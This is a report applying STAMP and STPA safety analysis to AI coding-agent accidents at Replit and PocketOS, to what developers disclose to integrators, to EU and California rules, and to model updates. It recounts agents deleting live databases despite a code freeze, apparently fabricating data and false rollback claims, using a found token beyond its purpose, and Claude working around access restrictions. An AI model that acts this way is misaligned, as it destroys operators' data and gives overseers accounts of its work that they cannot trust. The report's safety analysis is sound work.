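A complete description of an unsafe control action has five parts. Here the controller is the agent, the type is "given when it creates a hazard", the action is the delete command, the context is that the target is the live database, and the last part is a reference to the hazard. Leveson and Thomas say the context must be the true state of the system. An agent's mistaken belief that the database is a test copy is a cause, which analysts should record in the next step and leave out of this description. The description then also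 covers an agent that correctly identifies the live database and deletes it anyway. The unsafe control action stays on the list even if the company has backups.

The last step is to ask how this could happen. Suppose the agent is working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and finds a storage volume. In its process model, the volume is part of staging, but it actually holds live data. The operator isn't worried about live data because it thinks the only token on the computer is for managing web addresses. The hosting provider's process model of the token is accurate, but the provider doesn't know that an agent has the token or what the agent is trying to do. When the agent sends a delete command with the valid token, the provider's software carries it out.

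Suppose the operator has told the agent to change nothing. The operator believes this instruction makes changes impossible and leaves the agent connected to the live database. The integrator knows that the instruction is only text for the AI model, and that the product has no setting to enforce it. The agent runs a query, gets nothing back, treats the database as broken, and deletes it to rebuild it.

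Both scenarios end in the same unsafe control action, a deletion, but if the agent in the second scenario had been given legitimate access to the database, a narrower token would prevent only the first. Such scenarios are much easier to write after an accident than before. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts using STPA have found the causes of accidents they had not been told about. Testing STPA this way on coding agents would be fairer than applying it to accidents the analysts already know about.

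### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit, which also provided the hosting. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the software. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, according to the technology news site The Stack.

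After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), writing, "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

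Lemkin and Replit had different process models of the database. Replit's apps then used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr said "we never thought" the development and live databases would be the same. Lemkin therefore did not know that an agent experimenting with the app was also working on its live records.

They also differed over the code freeze. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, and Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". He treated the freeze as an order and expected it to hold, but Replit had no mechanism to enforce it. SaaStr later concluded that a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit's platform, and thought that competing products had the same problem.

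What happened inside the agent is less clear. The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but this self-description explains very little. SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin accused it of then making up reports and user data to cover up the deletion. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

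The confusion over backups is better documented. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not use rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory guide mentioned that rollback covered database changes, but SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on the subject. That lack of access would be enough to explain the false statement, without any attempt at a cover-up.

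In STAMP's terms, Lemkin was using the agent as his sensor, and it was no more reliable than the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. The agent could fluently describe the state of the database whether or not it had the information, and Lemkin relied on its description just after it had damaged the database.

The case does not fit Neumann and Singh's account perfectly. Replit managed both the agent and the hosting, so one company could see most of the chain between the AI model and the data. Replit knew that the agent had access to live records, but the operator, who was relying on the freeze, did not.

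Replit announced changes within days. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on 24 July that a version with separate development and live databases was already in public testing. Replit also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything, and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode amounted to a real freeze.

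According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads from a copy of it. For most customers, this replaces a rule the agent had to follow with a limit on what it can do. Under an older arrangement, an app and a user's copy of it could go on sharing a database, including in their published versions, until Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

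The agent can still affect live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by renaming a column, and Replit applies the change to the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. However, if the user does not confirm that a column was renamed, the data in it is lost, so the user's process model matters again. Replit also lets customers restore a live database to an earlier point, up to 7 days back on one plan and 28 on others.

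### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its team was using Cursor with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its live database with the hosting provider Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that a credential did not match. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to tell Railway to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

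Railway's account agrees on the main facts. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's computer and used it on a live volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's software handled the request as it would one from an automated deployment script.

Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web addresses. He writes that they did not know it could also delete volumes, that they received no warning when they created it, and that they would never have stored it if they had known. Railway's systems gave the token access to everything in the account.

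The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a safer token. Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, explains more exactly that customers could restrict where a token worked but not what it could do there. A token for changing web addresses in the live system could also delete that system's volumes. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens had no limits, but the limits Railway describes might not have saved his database.

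Crane both overestimated and underestimated the protection his backups gave him. Railway stored volume backups in the same volume they were backing up, as its documentation stated, so the customer's ordinary backups appeared to have been deleted with the database. "I thought we were protected", he told ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). He restored his next most recent backup, which was three months old, and spent Saturday helping rental firms piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars.

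But the data still existed. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored everything within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. More than 30 hours after the accident, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether the data could be recovered. Some later coverage still treated the data as lost. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), published on 4 May, describes a company working from the old backup with large gaps in its data, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) had reported the recovery a week earlier.

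PocketOS had also relied on written rules. Crane says the project's configuration contained "explicit safety rules", in addition to Cursor's own instructions and its advertised protection against destructive commands. He concluded afterwards that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He doesn't say which approval settings his team used, so it is unclear whether Cursor's approval step failed or was turned off.

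One of those rules, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so on a strict reading the rule did not apply. Most people would think that a ban on overwriting code obviously extends to deleting the company's data. The agent also applied the rule this broadly in its reply to Crane, but only after the deletion. People who write such rules have to guess which cases an AI model will treat as similar.

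In the same reply, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, this was a textbook process-model mismatch. But the statement is weak evidence, because an AI model composes such an explanation when someone asks for it, and Replit's agent had been wrong about what it had just done to a database. The command would not have exposed the mistake, because it identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers and did not indicate whether the data was live.

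Railway was also wrong about how its own product worked. According to Crane, Cooper's first response was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for it. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that programs use, the API, deleted volumes at once. This resembles asynchronous evolution, because one route to the same action became safer while the other stayed as it was. An earlier post by Abdelwahab about how Railway built the delay shows that Railway's code would delete a volume immediately if the request did not ask for a delay or lacked certain details, such as the user's identity. Somebody at Railway therefore knew that immediate deletion was possible, although the post does not establish that the agent's command took that path.

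Abdelwahab traces the problem to assumptions about who would use the API. Railway built it for engineers and their scripts, and someone who runs a deletion script normally knows what it deletes. An agent, he writes, may not distinguish staging from live data, or may have "a model of it that's wrong". This is close to STAMP's diagnosis, though he doesn't use its vocabulary. He also has an interest in directing attention to the agent.

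Railway changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, applied a delay to the backups as well, and said it would make each token's scope clearer. It recommends that agents connect through a dedicated service with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools, and access only to projects that the user selects. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the PocketOS agent found an old token in a file and used the API directly, without going through any such service.

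### Were these ordinary access-control errors?

Many engineers would say that neither accident needs a theory. The Stack suggests that Lemkin should have read the manual, and questions whether "production" is the right word for a project he had put together in days to test a product. The Daily WTF blames PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where a junior programmer or an agent could find it. IANS Research quotes the view that the most frightening detail is that the agent had credentials that authorised the deletion. On this reading, a careless trainee could have done the same damage, and the relevant precautions are decades old: keeping test and live data apart, giving each token only the powers it needs, and storing backups somewhere else.

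This is largely right about prevention. If the token had only allowed changes to web addresses, Railway would have refused the delete command regardless of what anyone believed about the token. This is consistent with STAMP, which counts a restricted token as a control.

STAMP adds an explanation of why the access was so broad. PocketOS thought it was storing a minor token, not giving an agent the power to delete its live database. Advice to guard powerful tokens carefully only helps people who know which of their tokens are powerful. If Crane's account is accurate, the mismatch passes the test for a cause, because he says his team would have acted differently with the right information. He had good reason to say so when he was publicly blaming his suppliers, but the claim is still plausible because few companies would knowingly keep such a token in an unrelated file.

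The access-control reading also explains little of what happened after the deletions. Both operators thought their data was gone when it was recoverable. Much of the harm to PocketOS came from that belief, since its customers spent a working day without records that Railway was able to restore in half an hour. Better permissions would have prevented the deletion, but once it had happened, PocketOS needed accurate feedback about the backups and a quick way to reach someone at Railway who could use them.

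STAMP explains less about the Replit deletion. Lemkin told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" if he had better understood how often AI products make false statements, although he would have checked the agent's claim about the lost data. He might have kept a copy elsewhere if he had known that the app had only one database. But Replit had connected the agent to live data and offered no way to enforce a freeze, so even an operator with an accurate process model would have had to rely on the agent to follow instructions.

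The parties disagree about who was to blame. Crane calls the accident a failure by Cursor and Railway. Cooper described it to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which makes both the agent and the token the customer's responsibility, though he also mentioned the outdated API. An analyst using CAST would ask why each party's decisions looked reasonable at the time, but the method cannot determine who owes whom compensation.

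It would also need evidence from Cursor and Anthropic, the two companies that have said least. When ABC News published its report on 30 April, it was still seeking comment from both, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. Crane put off the question of how much responsibility lay with the AI model and how much with the product built on it. Answering that question would require knowing what Anthropic had told Cursor about how Claude Opus 4.6 behaves when it gets stuck and has access to a terminal, and what Cursor had reported back.

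## What developers tell deploying firms and what they hear back

Anthropic and Cursor may have shared information privately, but most integrators depend on what a developer publishes. With a new AI model, a developer usually releases a system card, a long report on the AI model's abilities, testing and safeguards. The developer also publishes documentation on how to build products with it. In STAMP's terms, these documents convey the developer's process model to the integrator, who passes part of it on to the operator. Boeing's manuals likewise conveyed its process model to pilots, including its errors and omissions.

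A system card also has to serve regulators, journalists and safety researchers. Much of the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A company adding the model to its booking software is more concerned with ordinary errors, such as how often the model will misread a date.

### The documents for one AI model

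Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying AI model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, describes the same arrangement. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is a usage guide for integrators. The table compares what an integrator can learn from these documents with what the integrator would still have to find out.

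| Subject | What Anthropic tells the integrator | What the integrator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | On long tasks, Fable 5.2 "sometimes" stops before the work is done, more often at low and medium effort | How often this happens in its own product, and what state a half-finished task leaves the data in |
| Tested conditions | Raising effort from medium to high improved scores on most of Anthropic's coding and office-work tests | Whether the results hold with its own instructions, tools and permissions |
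| Assumed safeguards | Fable will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and the product must handle these refusals | Whether anything will stop an agent from deleting its user's data |

"Effort" is a setting for how much an AI model thinks before it answers or acts. Anthropic warns that the same setting can produce different amounts of thinking in different models, and tells integrators to rerun their own tests rather than carry over a setting from an earlier version.

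The guide reports some instructions that do not work. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking first at medium effort and above. Lemkin needed a similar warning that his code freeze instruction might have no effect. For early stopping, the guide includes a paragraph that integrators can add to their standing instructions, asking the AI model to be persistent. But stopping early "sometimes" could mean one task in ten or one in a thousand, and an integrator whose agent works unattended overnight would design the product differently for each.

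Developers often report failures as comparisons. In a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks. But an integrator can't use the ratio to estimate how many incidents to expect without knowing Sol's rate, and its customers' tasks may be nothing like OpenAI's.

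The test settings matter as well. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because this covers the vast majority of usage, and tests capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible. However, an integrator who puts the two sets of results side by side may picture a single product that is as capable as one set suggests and as safe as the other, and nobody has tested that product. (Whether an AI model behaves the same way in tests as in use is a further problem.)

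The documents also contain mistakes. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. Both companies list such corrections in a change log, but an integrator who saved the first version will keep using the old numbers unless somebody checks for corrections.

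### Parts made for unknown cars

Car manufacturers have a procedure for a similar problem. A company that makes control chips may sell them to a dozen manufacturers without knowing which vehicles will use them. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier designs the part to meet the requirements a vehicle manufacturer would probably have, and hands over a written list of its assumptions. The manufacturer must check them against the actual car. If one does not hold, somebody must change the car or the part, and analyse what else the change affects. A list like this would have given the Ariane 5's engineers a chance to notice that their inherited navigation software was designed for the older rocket's trajectory.

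Suppose the supplier assumes that a separate timer will reset the chip within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. An engineer at the car manufacturer can look for the timer, measure how fast it acts and record the result. The supplier also gives the chip's expected failure rate and the share of faults that its self-tests should detect. For the most critical functions, the standard sets a target of fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation, so the engineer can calculate how much of that allowance the chip uses.

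Comparing an AI model with a chip is slightly unfair, because ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software either. Software faults are design errors, which the standard addresses through requirements, reviews and tests. But a software part built under the standard comes with requirements for a defined function, and its supplier has tested it against them. A general-purpose AI model comes with no such requirements or tests for most of the work its customers give it.

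Developers also don't give deploying firms assumptions of use in the car industry's sense. They do publish acceptable use policies, but these mostly list forbidden purposes, such as making weapons. A customer can obey the whole policy and still run the AI model in circumstances the developer never tested. For a coding agent, an assumption of use might read: "We tested this AI model without access to live data. If your product gives it such access, something outside the AI model must block destructive commands." An integrator could check its product against that statement in an afternoon.

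A developer could describe the conditions of each test it has run, including the tools and permissions the AI model had, even though it could not write down every assumption behind a model that people use for contracts, medical questions and car rentals. The integrator would then know which conditions the evidence covers. The operator, who is often the one connecting the agent to a live database, would know only if the integrator passed the descriptions on.

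### Legal duties in both directions

The EU AI Act makes part of this exchange a legal duty. It calls the operator the "deployer" and uses "provider" for both the developer of a general-purpose AI model and the firm that puts a finished AI system on the market, usually the integrator. Most of the articles in the table apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit.

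| Provision | Who must inform whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Developers inform integrators about the AI model | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Article 13 | Integrators give operators instructions, including accuracy and known risks | Not yet |
| Article 25 | Suppliers help the firm responsible for a high-risk system | Not yet |
| Article 26 | Operators monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | Not yet |
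| Article 72 | Integrators collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Not yet |
| Article 73 | Integrators report serious incidents to the authorities | Not yet |
| California's SB 53 | Developers publish a report on each new AI model and report critical incidents to the state | Yes, since January 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 also concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they will take effect on the same dates.

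Article 53(1)(b) is therefore the main European duty to inform integrators now in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore it. Developers must give integrators enough information for a good understanding of the AI model's capabilities and limitations, including at least the items in Annex XII. That annex covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and architecture, input and output formats, licence, training data, and the tools needed to integrate it. It does not cover failure rates or test results, though Annex XI requires developers of the most powerful models to include test results in the file they keep for regulators. An integrator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without failure rates or test results, but the duty does not override the protection of developers' trade secrets.

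The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form that developers can use to comply. The form marks which entries are for integrators and which are only for the authorities. Developers who sign this part of the Code also promise to answer an integrator's reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused. An integrator that knows what to ask may find the right to ask more useful than the form, because it can ask about its own case.

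Article 13 will be more demanding, requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate it is, the conditions under which its provider tested it, and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. This is close to the car industry's list of assumptions. The integrator will have to supply these details even though Annex XII does not oblige the developer to provide the test results behind them. Article 25 partly closes this gap by requiring the integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the integrator needs. If a firm turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the article also requires the original provider to cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out that use.

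In the other direction, Article 26 requires the operator of a high-risk system to monitor it and to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. The provider then generally has up to 15 days to inform the authorities under Article 73, and less if somebody has died. The provider of the finished system is usually the integrator, and none of these articles obliges the integrator to tell the developer what happened, so the developer may not find out.

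Article 55 of the EU AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful AI models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Developers can report only the incidents they hear about, so the Code of Practice asks them to tell integrators and users how to contact them.

SB 53 covers a narrower set of events. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or an AI model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the law does not require integrators or operators to do so.

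The deletions at Replit and PocketOS would probably not have triggered any of these reporting duties, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody was hurt, and coding software is not in itself high-risk under the Act. Other companies learned of the accidents because the two customers complained publicly.

### What developers choose to publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose publicly. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The drop somewhat overstates the decline in disclosure, because the 2025 edition added new questions and several companies.

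Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives much higher transparency scores to firms that sell mainly to other businesses. The gap is widest for "upstream" information, which covers the data, labour and computing power that went into an AI model. The four business suppliers averaged around five times as many points in this category as the other nine companies. Upstream information helps an integrator whose lawyers are asking about copyright, but it is little help in predicting what an agent will do when a credential does not match.

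The total score is a poor measure of what integrators receive, because it excludes anything a developer shares privately under a contract and counts much that is irrelevant to a particular product. The most relevant finding here is that developers disclosed especially little about how people use their AI models after release and what effects that use has. Some developers may not know, because their contracts limit what they can see.

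### What developers can see of their customers

An AI model usually runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so every request passes through them. Many business customers do not want anyone to keep a copy of their requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention as an arrangement in which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the AI model's replies after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. A hospital or a bank may require this before it uses the product, but the developer then has no record to examine if something goes wrong.

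Automated checks can still run on each interaction as it happens, but some problems can only be seen across several interactions. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop, which is how Lemkin described what happened to him.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that, to allow monitoring, it would keep all prompts and outputs for its most powerful AI models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI responded in August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions. The records stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI still reserves the right to make particular AI models ineligible for zero retention.

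Two weeks later Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) said that the company had worked with more than 100 customers on a way to store monitoring data in cloud storage that the customers control. Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible customers until the system was ready. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in late November. Anthropic does not charge for it, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and transfers.

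These systems preserve privacy by giving the developer very little detail. When OpenAI's software flags something, OpenAI sees the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share more. The developer can count alerts and notice that a category is growing, but it needs the customer's help to find out why an agent ignored an instruction.

The designers of these systems were also mainly looking for misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and stolen customer credentials. Accidents are harder for a developer to recognise. Anthropic could in principle have had every message between PocketOS's agent and Claude Opus 4.6, but it still could not have told from the delete command that the volume held live bookings. Monitoring for misbehaviour comes closer to what an accident investigator would need, and OpenAI now runs it whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools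 for an outside customer. But an agent can also do damage by faithfully following instructions that are based on a mistake.

Customers often have commercial reasons not to tell the developer what happened in an accident. An integrator's standing instructions and choice of tools are part of what it sells. It may also compete with its supplier, as Cursor does with Anthropic, which makes its own coding agent, Claude Code. A detailed accident report would show a competitor how the product works and where it is weak.

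Secrecy also limits what developers pass on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), one of a series of reports the company publishes between system cards, discloses among other things that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and much of the detail, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An integrator can learn from the report that this behaviour occurs, but will struggle to judge whether its own product would allow it.

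### The hospital risk score

Sometimes reports are missing because nobody has arranged to collect the information, rather than because of privacy or secrecy. This was so in the main case of *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), a study by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Walsh and Schulker first selected 100 cases from the AI Incident Database in which AI had caused tangible harm or nearly done so, and coded each for the loss and the hazard that led to it.

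All 100 cases fitted into 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These mostly involved AI that moves, such as vehicles, but some involved software that helps doctors make decisions. A common cause was a failure to keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were the next most common, mainly from decision software in courts, workplaces and social services, where the usual hazards were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit.

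None of these losses or hazards is unique to AI, which supports using a general method such as STPA on AI products. Walsh and Schulker think the unsafe control actions behind them, and the remedies, may be more specific to AI. Their counts can't show how often AI causes each kind of harm, because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and submitted, and the selection left out intangible harms.

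They then applied CAST to one incident. A health system had a programme of extra care for patients with complicated needs but could afford only a limited number of places. It used an algorithm to give each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile joined the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. This implies that the programme had left out other Black patients who were as sick as its white participants.

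The engineers had trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. But some groups use less care than they need, so their claims are lower than those of equally sick people, and the algorithm underestimated their needs.

The engineers had no better measure of need and knew little about the medical and social background. The administrators approved the algorithm without being able to see how it worked. The doctors trusted it, and may have shared its bias when they chose patients themselves. None of the three groups had feedback on how well the algorithm was working once it was in use.

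If this were a coding agent deployment, the engineers would be the developer, and the administrators and doctors would be on the operator's side. All of them treated the score as a measure of need, so their process models did not conflict. The administrators and doctors knew things about their patients that could have led them to ask what the score predicted, but the control structure gave them no regular way to share that knowledge with the engineers.

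Feedback would have helped only if it measured how sick the patients were. If the engineers had checked the algorithm's predictions against the next year's claims, the results could have looked excellent, because the algorithm predicted claims. Walsh and Schulker suggest counting the active chronic conditions of the patients enrolled. A hospital could do this from its own records and share the totals with the engineers without identifying anyone.

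They recommend involving medical experts and a diverse panel in designing and reviewing the algorithm, training it to predict a measure of health instead of claims, collecting and publishing anonymised results, and trying other ways of dividing the work between the algorithm and doctors. For instance, the algorithm could recommend patients to a doctor or check the doctor's own decisions. They doubt that putting a doctor in charge would be enough, since doctors may trust the score too much or share the algorithm's bias. They did not test any of these changes.

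The hospital's engineers had one algorithm with one purpose, so a single well-chosen number could have exposed their mistake. The developer of a general-purpose AI model would need a different number for almost every product built on it, and usually only the integrator or the operator can choose that number.

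## When the AI model changes and its users do not know

An integrator's measurements of how an AI model behaves in its product may be out of date a month later, because the developer can change the model or the software around it while the product stays the same. This is a case of asynchronous evolution. Each change described here began with an engineer's decision, unlike wear in a valve, even where the harmful effect was an accident.

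### The layers beneath a product

Five things can change without any action by the integrator.

| Layer | Example of a change | Who knows | Who may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the AI model further | The developer, and integrators that select versions by name | Users of a product that updates automatically |
| System prompt | Someone adds a line asking for shorter answers | The firm that runs the product | The product's users |
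| Safety filters | The developer makes a filter stricter | The developer | Integrators, until the product refuses something it used to do |
| Routing | Requests go to different servers or to another AI model | The developer or cloud company | Integrators and operators |
| Serving software | Engineers change how the software picks each word | The developer's engineers | Integrators and operators |

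A firm that builds on the developer's API usually writes its own system prompt, so it knows when that changes. In ChatGPT or Claude Code the developer is also the integrator and controls all five layers. (Integrators can also change the weights themselves, through fine-tuning.)

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated AI model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks before release did not prevent this.

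OpenAI trains an AI model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

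The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

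The live comparison was a poor check for flattery. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and rewarding the AI model for such ratings had probably helped to cause the flattery, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. The F-15 pilots over Iraq had the same problem when they compared sources that all drew on the same daily orders.

A wrong process model explains only part of OpenAI's decision. The company had a warning from its own testers and gave it too little weight, which it later called "the wrong call".

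OpenAI did not announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have talked to the old version, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

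### Faults in serving Claude, August and September 2025

OpenAI had changed the AI model on purpose. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a case in which the weights stayed the same, but there were three overlapping bugs in the systems that deliver the model's answers.

One fault misrouted requests. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The peak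 rate was 0.18% for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and the rate was below 0.0004% for those who used Google's.

Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

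The third was harder to find. An AI model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software then picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method of finding these tokens. On TPUs this method sometimes dropped the most likely token because of a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem had been masking the fault. In late August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

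Anthropic opened a formal incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing bug began. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass a test that checks only the final result. The compiler fault also appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

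Anthropic's privacy rules limited when its engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The reports they did receive were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no system for matching complaints to recent engineering changes and did not immediately connect the two.

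Customers also had incomplete information. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, listed two bugs and described both as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added that one of them had also affected Claude Opus 3. The full report, on 17 September, listed three bugs and gave 18 September as the date the routing fix would reach every platform. An integrator that had read only the first notice might reasonably have blamed its own product for any later problems.

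### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar run of complaints seven months later. This time Anthropic had changed Claude Code itself in three ways and left the weights and the API unchanged.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Telling users about the change evidently did not ensure that they understood how it would affect their work.

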